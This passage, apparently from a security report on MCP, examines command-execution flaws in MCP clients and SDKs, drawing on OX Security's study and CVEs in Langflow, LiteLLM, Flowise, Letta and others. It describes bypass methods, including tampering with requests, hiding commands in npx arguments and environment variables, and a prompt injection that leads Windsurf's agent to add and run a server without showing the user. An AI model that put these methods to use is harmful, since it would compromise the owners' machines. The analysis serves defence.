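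| Irreversible | A leaked password; a sent message | Limit the consequences |

The same action can belong in different rows on different computers. A programmer who has committed a source file to version control can restore that version after a bad edit, but may have no copy of later changes. Backups also have to be out of the program's reach, and a local server that runs under the user's account can usually delete one kept in a neighboring folder. Disposable file systems and snapshots can make more changes reversible, but only changes to the files they contain.

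Persistent effects are easy to miss because the failure appears to be over. If a failed launch adds an entry to the assistant's configuration file, the assistant will run the new command the next time it opens. If the launch creates a scheduled job, that job may not run until hours later. Correcting the original launch command doesn't remove the entry or the job. After running an untrusted command, a user should check startup items, scheduled jobs and configuration files as well as documents.

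When secrets leak, replacing them quickly matters more than cleaning up. Replacing an API key makes the stolen copy useless, but an attacker may already have used that copy to download a customer list. If an unknown program has run under the account, it is prudent to assume that the program read every key it could reach, whatever error the client showed.

### Processes that outlive the server

Ending the process that the client started doesn't necessarily end everything that process started. With a launcher, the processes might look like this:

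```text
host
└─ npx
   └─ node (the notes server)
      └─ a helper that copies the database
```

The client directly controls only `npx`. If it ends only that process, the server and its helper may keep running without their original parent. A proposed fix for MCP's Java SDK finds all the launcher's descendants and ends them before the launcher itself. The search works from a snapshot, so it may miss a process that starts during the shutdown.

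In a normal stdio shutdown, the client closes the server's standard input, waits for the server to exit, and forces it to exit if necessary. On Linux and macOS, the Python SDK puts each server in its own process group, which the server's descendants normally join. To force an exit, the SDK sends the whole group SIGTERM, which requests termination. After up to two seconds, it sends SIGKILL, which a process can't ignore. According to the Model Context Protocol source, signaling the group reaches descendants even if their immediate parent has already exited.

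However, a process that leaves the group survives "by design". Long-running background services have good reasons to leave, and malicious programs can leave too. On Linux and macOS, a server that exits promptly when its input closes can also leave ordinary children behind, because the Python SDK doesn't force the group to exit in that case. On Windows, the SDK's Job Object normally ends the remaining children. None of these methods affects a scheduled job, because the operating system's scheduler starts it later, so it is never a descendant of the server.

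### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is a unique value that identifies one intended action. The client sends the same key with every attempt, and the server records it with the result. If the key arrives again, the server returns the saved result and doesn't repeat the action. For the notes database, simplified code could look like this:

```python
def add_note(key, text):
    with database.transaction():
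        if database.has_result(key):
            return database.get_result(key)
        note = database.insert(text)
        database.save_result(key, note.id)
        return note.id
```

A transaction makes the database save all the changes inside it or none of them. If the server crashes before the transaction ends, the database contains neither the note nor the key, and a retry starts cleanly. If it crashes afterwards, the retry finds the key. In the earlier example with *q* = 0.1, the function would still run 1.111 times on average, but it would insert the note only once. The database must also enforce unique keys, in case two attempts arrive at the same time.

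The server has to store its keys on disk, because the crash that led to the retry would erase them from memory. It also has to keep them longer than any client might go on retrying.

The JSON-RPC request ID can't serve as the key for recognizing a retry, because MCP requires a new ID when a client resends a lost HTTP request. The key has to be an ordinary tool argument, and the language model fills in those arguments. If the model generates a new key for the second attempt, the server treats the retry as a new action. One solution is to have the server create the key. For example, a first tool, `prepare_note`, returns a value such as `draft_52`, and a second tool, `save_note`, accepts that value only once. If the reply to `prepare_note` never arrives, a retry only leaves an unused draft behind.

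Idempotency keys also matter when no error has occurred. Under Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), a server that needs more information returns a request for input, and the client repeats the original call with the answer. If `share_note` saved the note and only then asked for Ben's address, the second call would save it again. If the user never answered, the note would stay saved but no email would be sent. CometAPI, a company that sells access to AI models, advises server authors not to complete purchases, deletions or other external changes before asking for input, and to use staged operations or idempotency keys.

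The server can include saved state in its request for input, and the client returns it with the answer. The specification recommends giving this state a short expiry and tying it to the user and the original request. These checks limit where and when someone can reuse the state, but they don't stop the same user from submitting it twice. A server that redeems vouchers must therefore keep its own record of used vouchers.

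An idempotency key prevents duplicates only in systems that recognise it. The notes server can save a note and a key in one transaction, but it can't include an outside mail service in that transaction. If the server sends an email and crashes before recording that it did, the retry sends the email again. To prevent this, the mail service would have to accept the key and detect duplicates too.

### Compensating actions

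When an action has already happened, a server may be able to offer a compensating action that offsets it, such as refunding a payment or deleting an added note. MCP has no general rollback message, so the server's developer has to build compensating actions as tools. For example, `share_note` could return the new note's identifier even when the email fails, and a `delete_note` tool could accept that identifier.

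Compensation often doesn't fully restore the original state. After a refund, the bank statement shows two transactions, and the customer may have lost a fee. Ben will still remember the first email after he receives a correction. If a colleague has since added comments to the unwanted note, deleting it also destroys their work.

A compensating action can fail like any other tool call. If the reply to a refund request never arrives, a retry could refund the customer twice, so the refund needs its own idempotency key. When a task has several steps, the agent usually has to undo them from last to first, for example by cancelling a delivery before deleting the order it refers to.

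The agent also needs an accurate list of what it did. The specification advises clients to log tool use, but the NSA found that many MCP implementations keep no logs or record only minimal details. The conversation with the model is a poor substitute for a log, because some of the calls that most need compensation never received a reply. A client can reduce this problem by recording each call and its key before sending the call. After a crash, an entry without a result identifies an action that somebody needs to check.

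## How outsiders get to choose the command

Launching a local server becomes a vulnerability when someone who should not control the launch command can influence it. A programmer who pastes a backup script into the command field by mistake loses some time and perhaps some files, but it is much worse if a stranger can fill in that field.

When a user adds an entry to the configuration file on her own laptop, the command in it can do nothing that she couldn't do by hand. The client code can be the same when a company puts an AI application on a web server, with a settings page for adding MCP servers. But a visitor who fills in that page chooses a command that runs on the company's machine, under an account that may hold the company's keys. The visitor then has remote code execution, the ability to run programs of their choice on someone else's machine.

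An outsider who controls only part of a command can still choose what code runs. If the program is always `npx`, for example, the outsider can pick the package it runs. Some permitted programs also run a command given as an argument, which is how OX Security got past the command filters in two products, Flowise and Upsonic.

### OX Security's study

OX Security published the largest study of this problem in April 2026. It began with GPT Researcher, an open-source program that searches the web and writes reports. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, the researchers noticed that the program's users could configure their own stdio server. Any operating system command entered there ran, even though an error followed. The researchers first suspected a library from LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, and then traced the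 behaviour to the MCP SDKs. LangChain and Anthropic both replied that the behaviour was expected.

The researchers then looked for other products that pass user input to `StdioServerParameters`, the part of the Python SDK that holds the launch command. Hosted platforms handled server settings differently, so they had to study each one before they could get a command through. They succeeded on six live platforms with real users. OX Security made over 30 disclosures to vendors and maintainers. Its April summary lists ten products with CVEs (public identifiers for vulnerabilities), and its more detailed *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists twelve.

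This is good evidence that many development teams made the same mistake independently. It doesn't show how common the mistake is, because the researchers looked for products that had it and OX doesn't report how many others they found safe.

OX's three best-known figures, 150 million downloads, 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances, are much weaker evidence. OX attributes the downloads to the Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust SDKs, so the figure appears to be a sum of package downloads. However, OX's *150M+ Anthropic Downloads Exposed to Takeover* has "50M+ downloads" in the text below that headline. Neither OX's summary nor its technical account gives a calculation for the 7,000 or the 200,000.

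Like MCP's other download counts, this one includes repeated automated downloads. More importantly, installing an SDK doesn't create the vulnerability. A programmer who writes a fixed launch command into an application leaves no part of it for an outsider to choose, and one who uses the SDK to build a server may never launch anything with it. The number of publicly accessible servers is also a poor measure, because an ordinary MCP server reached over HTTP doesn't start programs chosen by the caller. None of the three figures counts machines on which an outsider could choose a command.

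OX Security states a source for one of its counts, the more than 915 instances of the product Langflow that it found through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. Even this count shows only how many instances were reachable, not which versions they ran or how their owners had configured them.

### Web forms that accept a command

Langflow is an open-source tool from IBM for building AI agents and workflows. Its settings page lets users add a stdio server by entering a command and arguments, which Langflow passed to the SDK without checking them against a list of permitted commands. Users were supposed to be logged in, but Langflow gave a login token to anyone who requested one. This is convenient on a laptop with one user, but it let a stranger get a token from a server open to the internet, add a "server" and run a command.

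OX reported this on 11 January 2026 and tried repeatedly to reach the maintainers, who did not acknowledge the report directly until 18 March. OX's advisory lists all versions as affected and gives no CVE number. The nearest match from the vendor is CVE-2026-17623. IBM's 31 July bulletin, *Langflow is affected by security vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol features*, attributes that flaw to improper validation of the command field in MCP server configurations. It affects versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.3, and IBM recommends 1.11.0 or newer.

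IBM gave CVE-2026-17623 a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 because the attacker needs an account, though only one with few privileges. It gives 9.8 to comparable flaws that need no account. The account requirement was little protection on a Langflow server that logged everyone in automatically.

The same bulletin includes CVE-2026-9077, which let a logged-in remote attacker write MCP server entries into the configuration files of code editors on the same machine as Langflow. Langflow meant to restrict this feature to local users. The next time an editor started its MCP servers, it could run the attacker's command without Langflow's involvement.

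LiteLLM, a gateway through which programs call many different AI models, had a similar flaw, CVE-2026-30623. Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, stress in *Security Update* that an attacker needed a valid LiteLLM key to exploit it. The flaw was still serious because a key let its holder run programs on the gateway, and an organisation might give a key to every developer who needs to call a model without intending to allow that. LiteLLM fixed the flaw in version 1.83.6-nightly, and the first stable release with the fix is 1.83.7. Only administrators can now add a server.

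Two of LiteLLM's affected functions let users preview a server before saving it. OSV's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, covers these functions separately and lists versions from 1.74.2 up to, but not including, 1.83.7 as affected. LiteLLM had to start a stdio server to preview its tools, so the command ran even if the user never saved the server. In that case, an administrator who later looked through the saved servers would not find the command.

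*CVE-2026-30623* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the LiteLLM vulnerability with a severity score of 9.8, which normally means that an attacker needs no account. But the vendor and OX both describe the attacker as authenticated.

OX found the same kind of flaw in several other products. What differed was mainly who could reach the form or the function behind it:

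| Product | Who could submit a command | CVE | Status according to OX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent Zero | Anyone who could reach the settings page | CVE-2026-30624 | Reported, no fix listed |
| Fay | Anyone who could reach the settings page | CVE-2026-30618 | Reported, no fix listed |
| Langchain-Chatchat | Anyone who could reach the settings page | CVE-2026-30617 | Reported, no fix listed |
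| Jaaz | Anyone who could send it network requests | CVE-2026-30616 | Reported, no fix listed |
| Bisheng | Anyone who registered an account | CVE-2026-33224 | Patched |
| LangBot | A logged-in user | CVE-2026-54449 | Affected up to version 4.10.0 |

The number for Jaaz, CVE-2026-30616, comes from OX's advisory. OX's summary instead lists CVE-2026-33224 for both Jaaz and Bisheng. OX doesn't explain the discrepancy, but it is almost certainly a copying error in the summary, because the two are separate products with separate code and the advisory lists a different number for each. Anyone checking whether Jaaz has a patch should search for the advisory's number.

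### Langflow's automatic login

Strangers could still log in to Langflow after the command field was fixed. IBM's *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* describes how anyone who could reach a Langflow server could get a token with full administrative rights, valid for 365 days. Langflow's default settings also let other websites make requests to it, so a web page might have been able to steal a token from a visitor's own copy of Langflow.

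In July, IBM (2026) described an attack that combined such a token with a Langflow function that executes Python code sent to it. This flaw, CVE-2026-9198, affected versions up to 1.10.0, and version 1.10.1 fixed it. In August, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue.

On 28 October, IBM disclosed four more flaws, two of them with scores of 9.8. IBM described one as "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control" (The Hacker News, *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers*, 2026). Trent (2026), in *MCP as the New Attack Surface*, identifies this flaw as CVE-2026-93680 and explains that earlier fixes had shortened the token's lifetime, but anonymous callers could still get it.

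The other critical flaw, CVE-2026-110186, allowed remote code execution through Langflow's own MCP interface, which offers Langflow workflows as tools to other AI applications. In Trent's reconstruction, an attacker with an administrator's session lists the available tools, uses them to create a workflow that contains Python code, and has Langflow run it. The attacker puts the code in the workflow rather than in a launch command, so a company that had disabled stdio servers in Langflow would still have been exposed.

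Every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 has the October flaws, and only 1.13.0 fixes them. Both 1.12.8 and 1.13.0 came out on 22 October, so the release date doesn't show whether a copy has the fixes. Version 1.13.0 also turns automatic login off by default. According to The Hacker News, IBM did not make clear whether turning off automatic login protects older versions, and offered no workaround for servers that can't upgrade.

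CISA's catalogue did not include the new flaws as of 30 October. By early November, though, the public attack toolkit Metasploit had a module for the login flaw. The module connects to Langflow's MCP interface without a password and lists the tools, but does not run any code.

### Options hidden from the settings page

Some applications offered only remote servers on their settings page but still accepted local ones behind it. Letta, a platform for agents that keep a memory between conversations, let users choose between two kinds of HTTP connection. When OX's researchers read the source code, they found that the server also accepted `stdio`. Simplified, the problem looks like this:

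```python
def test_connection(settings):
    if settings.type == "stdio":     # the page never offers this
        return start_program(settings.command, settings.args)
    return connect(settings.url)
```

Users can edit a web page's requests before they reach the server, so limiting the options on the page doesn't limit what users can send. The researchers logged in to Letta, pressed "Test connection", intercepted the request, changed the connection type to `stdio` and added a command. Letta's production server then ran that command.

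DocsGPT, an application for asking questions about documents, had the same flaw (CVE-2026-26015). OX's summary calls the method "MITM transport-type substitution". MITM stands for man-in-the-middle, which usually means an attacker who intercepts and alters messages between two other parties. But the researchers altered only their own requests, so encrypting the connection would not have stopped them.

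The fix is to reject `stdio` on the server, or to remove that branch of the code if no user is meant to reach it. Both companies had patched their official websites by the time OX published its advisory. People who run their own copies may still be vulnerable, since the advisory lists all versions of Letta as affected, along with DocsGPT 0.15.0, which was then the latest release.

### Web pages that send requests to local programs

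A program that accepts requests only from the same computer can still receive them from an attacker, because the user's browser runs on that computer too. A malicious web page can make the browser send a request to a local address. Browsers often prevent the page from reading the reply, but an attacker who only wants to start a program doesn't need to read it.

In MCP Inspector, the Model Context Protocol project's tool for testing servers, a developer enters a launch command on a web page and a local proxy starts the process. Before version 0.14.1, the proxy didn't authenticate requests, so if a developer opened a malicious website while the Inspector was running, the site could send the proxy its own launch command. Version 0.14.1, from June 2025, requires a secret token with each request and checks which site the request came from. OX Security lists the flaw, CVE-2025-49596, among earlier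 reports by other researchers that stem from the same core issue. OX also describes a similar attack on GPT Researcher, CVE-2025-65720, in which a crafted web page runs a command on the machine of someone using the program locally. OX lists no fix for the GPT Researcher flaw.

The request doesn't have to contain a launch command, as a case from September 2026 shows. OpenCode, Anomaly's open-source coding agent, can run a local server with a function for upgrading OpenCode to a chosen version. Tafani-Dereeper (2026), in *Discovering and exploiting a remote code execution vulnerability in OpenCode (GHSA-632h-h47v-g4x4)*, found that a web page could call this function. OpenCode attached the requested version to its own package name and passed the result to a package manager such as npm. But npm accepts a web address in place of a version number, so an attacker's page could supply the address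 of a malicious package, and npm would download it and run its install hook.

Tafani-Dereeper, who works at the monitoring company Datadog, demonstrated this attack on OpenCode 1.18.21. It worked only if the developer had the local server running when they opened the page. OpenCode started npm directly, without a shell, but this didn't prevent the attack because npm did what its arguments specified. Checking that the value was a plain version number would have stopped the attack.

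### Prompt injection and configuration files

A coding assistant can usually edit files, including its own MCP configuration. An attacker who can influence what the assistant writes may be able to add a launch command without any access to the computer. The usual method is prompt injection, in which the attacker places text in material the assistant reads so that the assistant follows it as an instruction.

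OX demonstrated this on Windsurf, an AI code editor. The victim visits the attacker's website and copies a prompt that looks harmless. When Windsurf fetches the site while working on the prompt, the site returns different content with a hidden instruction. Windsurf then adds a new server to `mcp.json`, its list of MCP servers, without first showing the user the change, and immediately runs the command. The entry stays in the file, so the command may run again later.

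This flaw is CVE-2026-30615. OX tested Windsurf 1.9544.26, lists all versions as affected and names no fixed release. The victim has to visit the site and give Windsurf the copied prompt, although neither action looks like permission to install software. Only the later steps are "zero-click", the term OX uses for the attack.

OX reports the same weakness in Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot, but only Windsurf received a CVE from this part of the study. In the other tools, the user has to approve at least one step before the assistant can change the configuration. Their vendors don't count a change the user approved as a vulnerability, even if the user didn't understand what it would do. The missing CVEs are therefore not evidence that the other tools resisted the attack.

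OX's summary names both Cursor and Windsurf as examples of zero-click injection, but then describes Windsurf as the only editor that needed no user interaction. Cursor does have a CVE for a related problem, CVE-2025-54136, which other researchers reported separately.

### Login addresses that reach a shell

Logging in to a remote server often starts a program on the user's computer, though connecting to one normally doesn't. Many remote MCP servers use OAuth, a standard that lets a person log in on a website and give a program limited access to an account. The server sends the client a web address for the login, and the client opens it in a browser. If the client builds a shell command around the address, a malicious server can send one that the shell partly interprets as a command, without changing the user's configuration.

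The best-known case is mcp-remote, a program that lets clients built for local servers use remote ones. The client starts mcp-remote over stdio, and mcp-remote forwards its messages to the remote server. Zealynx's *mcp-remote OAuth shell injection (CVE-2025-6514)* identifies the cause as a malicious `authorization_endpoint`, the field that contains the login address. The injected command could run during connection setup, before the user had called any tool. Version 0.1.16 fixed the flaw in 2025.

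Other clients had made the same mistake. In September 2025, Veria Labs' *From MCP to Shell* described attacks of this kind on Claude Code and Gemini CLI. Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* traces part of the problem to third-party libraries for opening a browser. A programmer who calls a function named `open` may not realise that it starts a shell on some systems. Functions built into programming languages, such as those in Python's `webbrowser` module, are generally safer.

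OpenCode had this flaw until 28 September 2026. On Windows and the Windows Subsystem for Linux, it used an old release of the `open` package, which put the login address inside a PowerShell command without escaping it. Someone had reported the risk to the package's developers in 2023, and version 11 of `open` fixed it, but OpenCode had not updated. The security company Pillar Security found the flaw in OpenCode and reported it to Anomaly on 29 August. It affects OpenCode 1.0.137 to 1.18.32 and is fixed in 1.18.33. macOS and Linux users were not at risk, because OpenCode opened the browser on those systems without a shell.

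A common precaution is to accept only addresses that begin with `http` or `https`, but it doesn't stop this attack, which works with an ordinary HTTPS address. Although OpenCode added that check, the update to `open` closed the hole, according to Pillar's researchers (reported in Poireault, 2026, *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw*). The researchers recommend starting the browser directly, without a shell.

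Pillar proposed a severity score of 9.8. That seems somewhat high, since that score normally assumes that the victim does nothing, and this attack works only when the developer starts the login. Adding the server or opening a session is not enough. But logging in is a routine step, and the server may have been harmless when the developer added it. An attacker could take over the server later, or buy its domain name after the owner lets it lapse.

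Anomaly released the fix as a routine code change, without a CVE or security advisory. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In on Windows* (2026) points out that vulnerability scanners will therefore not flag the affected versions, so users have to check the version number themselves. Anomaly's security policy places user-configured MCP servers "outside our trust boundary". This is reasonable for a local server, which the user has already allowed to run code, but harder to defend for a remote server. A developer who adds a web address has agreed to exchange messages with the server, not to run its commands on their machine.

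### Tool arguments that reach a server's code

Attackers can also exploit a legitimate server through its tools' arguments, without changing the launch command. For example, if a tool pastes a file name into a shell command, injected text may lead the model to supply a "file name" that contains a second command. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) searched 39,884 open-source server repositories for code that passes tool arguments to dangerous functions, then had an AI agent try to trigger each suspected flaw on a running copy. It counted a flaw only if the attack had an observable effect, and found 106 new ones, which had received 67 CVE numbers by publication. These include unsafe file access and network requests as well as command execution. The agent often removed suspicious characters from the arguments, which made some attacks harder, and one took eight rounds of rewritten prompts.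 *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) also looked for dangerous combinations of tools, such as one that writes a script and another that runs it. Its system produced 27,123 reports from 10,121 servers, 31% of them about combinations. Analysts checked 150 reports from a sample of 100 servers and reproduced 124, so most of the 27,123 reports are unconfirmed. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested live servers on the internet in July 2026 and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities in the 414 servers it audited. Of those 414, 91.8% did not use OAuth, a figure that applies only to remote servers because a local stdio server has no login page to protect.

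## Consent dialogs, command allowlists and the dispute over who must check

An outsider's command usually enters through an application such as Langflow, which passes it to an MCP SDK that starts the process. Either program could refuse the command. OX Security wants the SDK to refuse by default, while Anthropic leaves the check to the application's developer.

### OX Security's complaint and Anthropic's replies

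Many products use the same SDK, so a single change to it would "instantly propagate protection to every downstream library and project", according to OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*. ITPro reports that the company's researchers don't expect tens of thousands of developers to find the problem one by one. The SDK does little to help them, since a call to `StdioServerParameters` looks much the same whether the programmer wrote the command or a stranger typed it into a form, and the SDK raises no warning in the second case.

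A change to an SDK reaches a product only after the product's developers adopt the new version and its users install the update, so the effect is not instant. But a safer default eventually reaches developers who never read security guidance, which is an advantage over fixing each product separately.

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. The flyingpenguin blog post *Ox Security Report* quotes Anthropic as calling the launch "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and the design "a secure default". ITPro quotes a different statement, in which Anthropic rejects the report because the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change".

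The reply about file changes applies to a coding assistant that asks before it edits its own MCP configuration. It doesn't apply to Langflow, where a stranger could fill in the command field and the machine's owner had nothing to approve. The "secure default" reply does apply to Langflow, but it holds only if the application prevents outsiders from setting the command, which Langflow didn't do.

Other vendors responded similarly. LangChain held application authors responsible for checking untrusted input, and FastMCP, a library for building MCP servers and clients, replied that stdio starts a process by design. Cursor pointed out that users must accept edits to `mcp.json`. Google called the behaviour in Gemini CLI a known issue and planned no near-term fix. OX Security publicly names 13 products and libraries whose maintainers rejected its findings. Some maintainers replied that the command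 runs in a sandbox. OX accepts that a sandbox can protect other users' data, but points out that an attacker could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency or relay traffic.

After OX's first report, Anthropic added a warning to the security policy that MCP adapters, particularly stdio ones, "should be used with caution". OX's researchers responded, "This change didn't fix anything" (The Register, quoted in MCP.Directory's *MCP Security 2026*, 2026). They were right that it left the code unfixed, and the July 2026 revision of the specification didn't restrict the launch either.

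Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", and that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox". The SDKs don't isolate servers, so anyone who wants to run them with fewer privileges has to arrange the isolation themselves. Injection bugs in the SDKs' own code count as vulnerabilities, as do sandbox escapes. If one side of a stdio connection only crashes or hangs the other, the project treats it as an ordinary bug.

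The two sides agree that STDIO can execute arbitrary local binaries, but disagree over whether this makes the SDK defective. Cantina's *how Anthropic's MCP stdio model turns configuration into code execution* quotes the line "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution" from notes of a maintainers' meeting on 31 March 2026.

### Hirschberg's objection

In *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”* (2026), Ben Hirschberg, chief technology officer of the security company ARMO, argues that plenty of developer tools read a command from a file and run it, and that nobody calls that a vulnerability in itself. He accepts that the CVEs are real and that the affected products had bugs.

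Hirschberg's best example is Git, the version control system. By design, Git runs scripts called hooks from a folder inside each repository. CVE-2024-32002 was a vulnerability because a crafted repository could write into that folder while Git was copying the repository to the user's machine, so copying it ran the attacker's script. Hirschberg describes the flaw as "Input crossing a trust boundary to reach it". A trust boundary is the point where data from someone with less authority enters a part of the system with more authority.

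In Langflow, the boundary lies between the web form and the launch command. The same SDK call is harmless in a program whose author hard-coded the command. LiteLLM's developers fixed their product without any change to the SDK, and this also supports Hirschberg's account of the cause.

Even if the application is at fault, that doesn't settle who should prevent the mistake. SQL injection, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a database command, is also the application's fault, but database libraries made it much rarer by offering a way to pass values separately from commands. When dozens of teams misuse the same function in the same way, it is reasonable to ask whether the function could be harder to misuse.

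Hirschberg also rates MCP's protection as medium, because Claude Desktop and Cursor require approval for each server and a restart of the client. That rating is too generous for MCP in general, since Langflow's form had no such step and Windsurf ran the attacker's new entry immediately. On coding agents, Hirschberg is closer to OX than the title suggests. Configuration formats of this kind assume that a person reviews the file before a tool acts on it, and an agent that can write the file breaks that assumption.

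### Why the allowlists in Flowise and Upsonic failed

Two of the products in OX's study, the open-source AI workflow builder Flowise and the agent framework Upsonic, checked commands against an allowlist of programs that included `python`, `npm` and `npx`. They also rejected characters such as `&`, `|` and `>`, according to OX Security's *Flowise (CVE-2026-40933) & Upsonic (CVE-2026-30625)*.

The character filter added little protection, because the SDKs start programs without a shell. Attackers could still run commands through the arguments, since `npx` has an option that runs a line of text as a command. OX's researchers submitted `npx` as the program and put their own command in the arguments. The launch went ahead because `npx` was on the allowlist.

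Blocking that one option wouldn't make `npx` safe to offer to strangers, because they could still choose which package it runs. `python` and `node` are no safer, since an attacker can pass them code directly. An allowlist is useful only if the programs on it are limited in what they can do, and these three can do almost anything.

OX treats the two failures as proof that developers can follow good practice and still ship vulnerable products, and flyingpenguin calls the Flowise case the most important in the study. But the case is evidence against allowlists of program names anywhere, including in an SDK. If the official SDKs had contained Flowise's list, the same command-line arguments would have bypassed it in every product built on those SDKs.

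Flowise's later patches show how hard it is to make a general-purpose launcher safe by removing its dangerous features. OSV's *CVE-2026-40933* (2026) gives the original flaw a severity score of 9.9 and lists versions before 3.1.0 as affected. OX's advisory lists versions after 3.1.0 instead, apparently because the inequality sign was reversed. An attacker needed an account to exploit the flaw directly, but Obsidian Security's *1-Click RCE in Flowise (CVE-2026-40933)* describes how an attacker without one can persuade an account holder to import a prepared chatflow (a saved workflow). The attacker's command runs during the import, before the user saves or starts anything. Obsidian's researchers also found the official patch easy to bypass.

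By version 3.1.1, Flowise was checking arguments thoroughly and blocked, among other things, the option that lets `npx` install a package without asking. But npm also reads its options from environment variables, which a user could set in the server's entry. Flowise's separate filter for variables rejected only four names, and the variable for this option was not one of them. Corgea's *Flowise* explains that a longer list would still have been inadequate because nobody can list every variable that changes how npm, Node.js or Python behaves.

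In May 2026, GitLab Advisory Database's *Flowise has an MCP Security Bypass that Enables RCE* (2026) recorded three more bypasses, which an attacker could combine to run commands. Version 3.1.3 dropped the list of forbidden variables. According to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-69263* (2026), the person who runs the Flowise server now lists the variables that may pass, and Flowise discards the rest. This is the better approach because omitting a harmless variable from the new list stops a server from starting, which its owner will report, whereas omitting a dangerous one from the old list let an attacker in.

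Upsonic's developers added a warning in version 0.72.0 about running arbitrary commands through stdio. The warning may make programmers more careful, but it does not stop an attacker who can already submit a task. OX still lists every version as affected.

### LiteLLM's patch

LiteLLM also uses an allowlist of program names. Its patch allows `npx`, `uvx`, `python`, `python3`, `node`, `docker` and `deno`, and whoever runs the gateway can add others, as Dholakia and Jaffer explain. LiteLLM checks the name when a user creates or changes a server, and again just before launch. The second check covers servers saved before the upgrade, since a malicious one would otherwise still start.

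The check covers only the last part of the program's path, so a file called `python` in any folder would pass. More importantly, every program on the list can run code that the caller supplies, which is the same weakness Flowise's list has. `docker` can start a container with the host's disk attached if LiteLLM's account has permission to use Docker. Dholakia and Jaffer describe no check on the arguments.

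LiteLLM's main protection is the other part of the patch, which limits adding and previewing servers to administrators. An administrator can probably still run nearly anything, which may be acceptable on a gateway whose administrators already control the machine. If they don't, or if someone steals an administrator's key, the list of allowed command names will provide little protection.

### Lists of complete commands

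A stricter allowlist contains whole commands instead of program names. Here are both kinds, in simplified form:

```python
# Program names only: the arguments are unchecked
if entry.command in {"npx", "python", "node"}:
    start(entry.command, entry.args)

# Complete commands: the user chooses a label
SERVERS = {
    "team-notes": ["npx", "-y", "@example/notes-database@2.1.0",
                   "/srv/notes.db"],
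}
start(SERVERS[request.server_id])
```

In the second version, the user's request contains a label and no command. If an attacker sends a label that isn't in the list, the lookup fails and nothing runs. Cantina recommends this arrangement, in which the user picks an ID from a catalogue of approved servers. The list entry also pins the package's version.

Most servers need some input from the user, such as a database path, and allowing it can make a strict allowlist less strict. A developer could let users fill in one argument and keep the rest fixed, but the application then has to check that the argument is the kind of value it expects. For a database path, it could require a file inside a particular folder and reject anything that begins with a hyphen, which the program might read as an option. This is much easier than deciding whether an arbitrary set of `npx` arguments is safe, because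 the developer knows what a database path looks like.

Environment variables and the working directory need the same controls as the command. Flowise's problem with npm shows that controlling only the command can leave a system open to attack through its environment variables.

### OX Security's proposals, case by case

OX Security suggested that developers configure the permitted commands in advance and let users choose among them. For a web application, this means a list of complete commands, which would have stopped the attacks on Langflow, LiteLLM and Flowise. It would also have stopped the attack on Letta, because even a request with a changed connection type could name only an approved server.

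An SDK can provide the mechanism for such an allowlist, but its maintainers can't fill it in because they don't know which servers a given company uses. They could allow commands by program name, which failed in Flowise, or approve public servers themselves, but there were already more than 10,000 of those a year ago. A fixed list would also break the main use of MCP on a desktop, since people add local servers to Claude Desktop or Cursor to get something the vendor didn't include, often a program they wrote themselves. If users can extend the list by editing a file, so can an agent that can write to that file.

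As an alternative, OX proposed that the launch fail unless the programmer had set a flag such as `allow_unsafe_command_execution=True`. According to flyingpenguin's summary of the proposals, the flag would be mandatory for any stdio configuration with dynamic arguments, which the program fills in while it runs. The SDK cannot enforce that condition because it receives commands as strings, whether the text came from a form or from the source code. It would have to require the flag for every launch or rely on programmers to know when they need it.

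A mandatory flag would help a programmer who hadn't realised that the function runs arbitrary commands. It might have stopped the attack on Letta, whose settings page never offered stdio. It wouldn't have helped with Langflow, where the developers meant to offer a command field and would have set the flag to make it work. Flowise's developers, who knew the risk and had written filters for it, would presumably have set it too. Existing programs would stop working until someone added the parameter, but that is a small change. Tutorials would soon include the flag and people would copy it without thinking, but code reviewers could still search for it. Of the changes OX proposed to Anthropic, this one requires the least work and is probably the easiest to defend.

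llmist, a program that can launch MCP servers, nearly combines the two ideas. According to its *MCP Security*, llmist starts a server only if the program's name is on a default list or the entry contains `trust: true`. It also rejects command strings that contain spaces or shell metacharacters. But the default list includes `npx`, `node` and `python`, so the programs most useful to an attacker don't need the `trust` setting.

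OX also proposed manifest-only execution, in which the SDK would launch servers only from manifests, files that describe a server and how to start it, and never from a free-form command. OX's account gives no format for these files, and the protection depends almost entirely on who can add one. An attacker could submit a manifest containing their own command if a web form accepted manifests from any visitor. Letting only administrators add them would have much the same result as a list of complete commands, in a form that different applications could share. OX also wanted marketplaces to require signed manifests, which would help in deciding whose manifests to accept.

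Manifests would cause the most trouble for programmers who are still writing a server. The weather server in the TypeScript tutorial, for example, runs directly from a source file that its author may change every few minutes. Either the author would have to write and approve a manifest, or the host would have to offer a developer mode that skips the requirement. If the host offered that mode, an attacker's installation instructions would start by asking the victim to turn it on.

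The table applies these proposals to attacks from OX's study and to the mcp-remote flaw. "Approved manifests" means manifests that an administrator or the user must accept before the first launch.

| Attack | Program names | Complete commands | "Dangerous" flag | Approved manifests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Langflow: any command in a form | No, if launchers are on the list | Stopped | No | Stopped |
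| Letta: stdio missing from the page but accepted | No, if launchers are on the list | Stopped | Possibly stopped | Stopped |
| Flowise: command hidden in arguments | No | Stopped | No | Stopped |
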